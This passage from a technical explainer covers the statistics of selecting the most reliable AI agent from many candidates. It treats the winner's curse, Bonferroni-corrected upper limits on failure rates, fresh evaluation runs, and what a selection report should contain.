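Missed failures are harder to find because they are among tens of thousands of apparently good runs. The team can instead run the grader on known failures, for example from weaker agents, and measure how many it catches. This may overestimate the share it catches from stronger agents if they fail in less obvious ways.

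### Perfect records by luck

Even with perfect grading and no blind spots, the best-looking of many agents may owe its record to luck. Suppose fifty agents all fail once in 1,000 runs and the team runs each of them 3,000 times. Any given agent has a 5% chance of not failing. The chance that at least one of the fifty doesn't fail is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

The team will choose an agent with no failures if there is one. By the rule of three, that agent's 95% upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 per 1,000. The exact limit is slightly lower, which puts it just below the true failure rate of 1 per 1,000. In this example, the chosen agent's upper limit is therefore below its true failure rate 92% of the time, when this should happen at most 5% of the time.

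The winner's curse is the tendency of the selected candidate to look better than it is because the team selected it for its results. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the problem is worst when there are many close competitors.

The lowest of several estimated failure rates tends to be too low, even when the estimates come from importance sampling. Suppose fifty equally reliable agents each get such an estimate, with a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the fifty estimates will typically be about 3.5 times too low.

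Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish between an error in the choice and an error in the figure reported for it. They compare the reported figure with the true value of the chosen option and with that of the best option. The difference between these two errors is the regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best. For failure rates,

$$(p_{\text{picked}} - \hat{p}_{\text{picked}}) - (p_{\text{best}} - \hat{p}_{\text{picked}}) = p_{\text{picked}} - p_{\text{best}}.$$

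In the earlier example, B's reported failure rate was 2 per 100,000, its true rate was 20 and A's was 10. The reported rate was therefore 18 below B's true rate and 8 below that of A, the best agent. The difference of 10 is how much choosing B instead of A raised the true failure rate. With fifty equally reliable agents, the choice doesn't affect the true failure rate, but the reported rate can still be badly wrong.

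Berman and colleagues find that the uncorrected estimates work best for choosing, because they use all the data. A team can therefore choose by the usual rule and correct the reported figure afterwards.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The simplest correction is the one behind the earlier limit of 6.9/*n* for fifty candidates, which divides the permitted error equally among them. For *k* candidates and a total error of 5%, the limit for an agent with no failures in *n* runs is

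$$\frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}.$$

| Candidates | Limit after 3,000 runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 per 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.2 per 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.8 per 1,000 |
| 50 | 2.3 per 1,000 |
| 500 | 3.1 per 1,000 |

This is the Bonferroni correction. Zrnic and Fithian explain that it is valid whenever the limits for the individual candidates are valid, regardless of how the candidates' results depend on one another. It therefore works even if the team tested every agent on the same situations. Exact limits for a single agent are valid even when no failures are observed, so the corrected limits are too.

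With fifty candidates, the correction more than doubles the limit, but almost all of that increase can be necessary. If all fifty agents failed 2.3 times per 1,000 runs and their results were independent, there would be a 4.9% chance that at least one showed no failures in testing. The corrected limit would then be wrong almost as often as the permitted 5%.

The count *k* has to include every agent that could have been chosen, even those dropped early. A team that tests fifty checkpoints but reports only the final three might give a limit of 1.4 per 1,000 when the correct limit is 2.3.

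### Fresh runs on the chosen agent

The team can also run the chosen agent again and report a figure based only on the new runs. Since these runs played no part in the selection, the rule of three applies without a correction. If the agent completes 3,000 new runs without failing, the limit on its failure rate is 1 per 1,000. These runs add 2% to the 150,000 used for the selection. Reaching the same limit with the Bonferroni correction would take 6,900 runs of each agent, with no failures by the winner, which is about 195,000 runs beyond the original 150,000.

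In the example of fifty equally reliable agents, the fresh test will probably show that the winner was lucky. In 3,000 fresh runs, the winner will fail three times on average, and it has a 95% chance of failing at least once. Three failures would give an estimate of 1 per 1,000 and an upper limit of 2.6 per 1,000.

The team shouldn't add the selection runs back in to make the sample larger. Three failures in 6,000 runs would give an estimate of 0.5 per 1,000, half the true rate, because the team chose this agent for having no failures in the first 3,000 runs.

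Before starting, the team should also decide how many fresh runs to use and what to do if the agent fails the test. If it rejects each agent that fails and tests the next, the result is again subject to the winner's curse. With ten agents that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 3,000 fresh runs without a failure. If the team is willing to try ten agents, it should use the limit for ten candidates.

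The 160,000 reference runs per agent in the DeepMind experiment played no part in the selection, so they served as a fresh test. If Uesato and colleagues had instead picked the agent with the best record in those runs, they would have needed new runs to evaluate it.

A fresh test should usually use direct sampling, because repeating the guided test would correct for luck in the first test but not for failures the predictor misses. Another 1,000 guided tests of agent B from the same proposal would have the same 99% chance of missing most of its failures.

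The fresh runs must also produce actual outcomes. Estimates from the failure predictor or a learned simulator would take less work, but they can understate how often the chosen agent fails. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how this kind of error arises in methods that use a statistical model to choose a treatment for each person and then a model to predict the benefit. The choices favour treatments that the model overrates, and the predicted benefit can be too high for the same reason.

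Splitting the data may not solve this, because two models trained on separate halves can share a bias. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, Bastani and colleagues made it impossible for any assignment to do better than chance. The model-based estimate was still an increase in employment of about 60%. Of the 55 papers they surveyed in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used such models to evaluate their policies.

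Bastani and colleagues study a harder problem than choosing one agent for every situation. They note that when there are only a few options and everyone gets the same one, the average observed outcome is an unbiased estimate for each option, so the usual corrections work. This also holds when the team counts each agent's failures, but not when it uses predicted failures instead.

### Newer methods when there are no failures

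Some statistical methods aim for tighter limits than Bonferroni without requiring new data. They are useful for many leaderboards, but most do not work when the winner has no failures.

Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction adjusts mainly for the candidates close to the best, rather than for all candidates. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two language models, it narrowed the set of models that could have the highest win rate from nine to six. The correction almost disappears when the winner is far ahead of the other candidates.

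The method needs a known bound on how far each estimate can be from the true failure rate. For results between 0 and 1, the team can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds even if no agent has failed. But with fifty agents and 3,000 runs each, it gives an upper limit of about 36 per 1,000, compared with 2.3 from the exact limits. The zoom correction can't improve on this, because the agents' estimates are too close together for it to exclude any.

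Excluding weak agents would gain little. If a method could validly exclude the ten weak agents from the invented set of fifty, the exact limit for an agent with no failures would fall from 6.9/*n* to 6.7/*n*.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, aim for a stronger guarantee than the Bonferroni limit's, which is right in at least 95% of selections overall but may be wrong every time a particular agent wins. Suppose one agent fails 3 times per 1,000 runs and the other 49 fail once in 10,000. After 3,000 runs each, the bad agent can realistically win only if it has no failures, and its limit is then 2.3 per 1,000, below its true rate of 3. This barely affects the overall guarantee because the bad agent almost never wins.

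A conditional guarantee requires the limit to be right at least 95% of the times that this particular agent is chosen. The results used for selection can't provide a useful limit of this kind when other agents have no failures, because the chosen agent must then also have none, whatever its true failure rate. Fresh runs provide the guarantee because their results don't depend on how the agent was chosen.

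Bakshi and colleagues make a conditional guarantee possible by adding randomness to the selection. The team usually picks the best-looking candidate but sometimes picks another, with probabilities calculated from the scores:

$$P(\text{pick } j) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{T_j}{\tau\,\sigma_s}\right).$$

Here *Tⱼ* is candidate *j*'s score, where higher is better, σₛ measures the spread of the scores, and τ sets the amount of randomness. Since the team knows how likely it was to pick the winner at any given score, it can correct the winner's estimate for the selection. In simulations with normally distributed and success-or-failure data, the resulting intervals were shorter than those from the zoom correction and reached the intended 95% coverage.

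For success-or-failure data, however, the guarantee holds only as the number of runs grows. The method also needs the variance of each candidate's results, and the estimated variance is zero when there are no failures. A version based on log-odds also requires success rates to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The simulations therefore don't support using the method for an agent with few or no failures.

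Bakshi and colleagues criticise data splitting because selecting on half the data and evaluating on the other half leads to worse selections. This is a serious drawback when no more data can be collected. But a team that can still run its agents needs fresh runs only to evaluate the winner, so it can use almost its whole budget for the selection.

Berman and colleagues compare several other corrections, mainly in simulations with two options and normally distributed outcomes. None was best in every case. Cross-fitting reduced bias best when the options were equally good, while the uncorrected estimate was best when they were far apart. Applying these methods to the fifty agents that fail once in 1,000 runs shows how differently they behave at zero:

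- **Cross-fitting** picks a winner using half of the runs and evaluates it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The evaluation runs average 1.5 failures per 1,500 runs, so the estimate is correct on average. But the two halves may pick different agents, and the result then describes neither of them.
- **The bootstrap** repeatedly resamples the recorded runs to estimate the bias. If an agent has no failures, every resample of its runs also has none. The version aimed at the best agent's failure rate therefore makes no correction at all. The version aimed at the selected agent's rate corrects only about 37% of the error on average, if it breaks ties at random.
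- **Shrinkage** moves each estimate towards the average of all the agents, and moves the noisiest estimates the most. The standard formula treats an agent with no failures as having no noise, so it may leave the most misleading estimate unchanged.
- **Empirical likelihood**, the basis of the new method that Berman and colleagues propose, considers only outcomes that appear in the data. For an agent with no failures, the only failure rate it allows is zero.

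A team can correct for selection by shrinking the estimated failure rates using a prior based on similar agents, as in the earlier comparison of agents with different numbers of runs. If the prior is right, an agent's posterior mean failure rate needs no further correction. But when many agents are tied at zero observed failures, the results provide little information about how reliable the best of them are, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed prior.

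The table compares the methods for putting an upper limit on the winner's failure rate in the fifty-agent example, when the winner has no failures in 3,000 runs.

| Method | Upper limit per 1,000 runs | Valid with no failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, uncorrected | 1.0 | No |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.3 | Yes |
| 3,000 fresh runs | 1.0 with no fresh failures, 2.6 with three | Yes |
| Zoom correction with Hoeffding's inequality | 36 | Yes, but too loose to be useful |
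| Randomised selection of Bakshi and colleagues | No reliable limit | No guarantee |
| Empirical likelihood method of Berman and colleagues | 0 | No |

When there are a few failures rather than none, methods based on the normal distribution produce a limit, but it can be far too low. For one failure in 3,000 fresh runs, the usual normal formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.9 failures per 1,000 runs, while the exact limit is 1.6. Fresh runs with an exact limit are therefore the best default. If the team can't run the agent again, the Bonferroni correction is a good alternative.

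### What to report

A report of the selection should let readers recalculate the limit and see how much of the choice was due to chance. For the invented set of fifty checkpoints, the report might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 checkpoints from one training process, none left out |
| Runs and failures | 10,000 direct runs each, with a full table of failures; 33 checkpoints had none |
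| Tie rule | Random choice among the 33, decided before testing |
| Fresh test | 60,000 direct runs of the chosen checkpoint, with 1 failure |
| Limit | At most 1 failure in about 12,600 runs, with 95% confidence |

The report should state the tie rule so that readers know the chosen checkpoint did no better in the selection test than 32 others. Otherwise they might take its selection as evidence that it was the most reliable. The report should also include results for any other checkpoints that the team tested afresh and rejected, because these results change the limit.

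If the team used guided tests, the report should give, along with the number of failures, the effective number of failures for each agent, the share of tests drawn from the stated distribution, and the results of any direct runs used as a check. If a model graded the runs, the report should also give the model's measured error rates and the number of flagged runs that a person reviewed.

The limit should appear next to the definition of failure and the distribution of situations, since it applies only to those. It is also easy to confuse with the estimated failure rate. One failure in 60,000 fresh runs gives an estimate of 1 in 60,000, but the true rate could plausibly be almost five times as high. A team that needs fewer than one failure in 20,000 runs therefore hasn't yet shown that this checkpoint is good enough.
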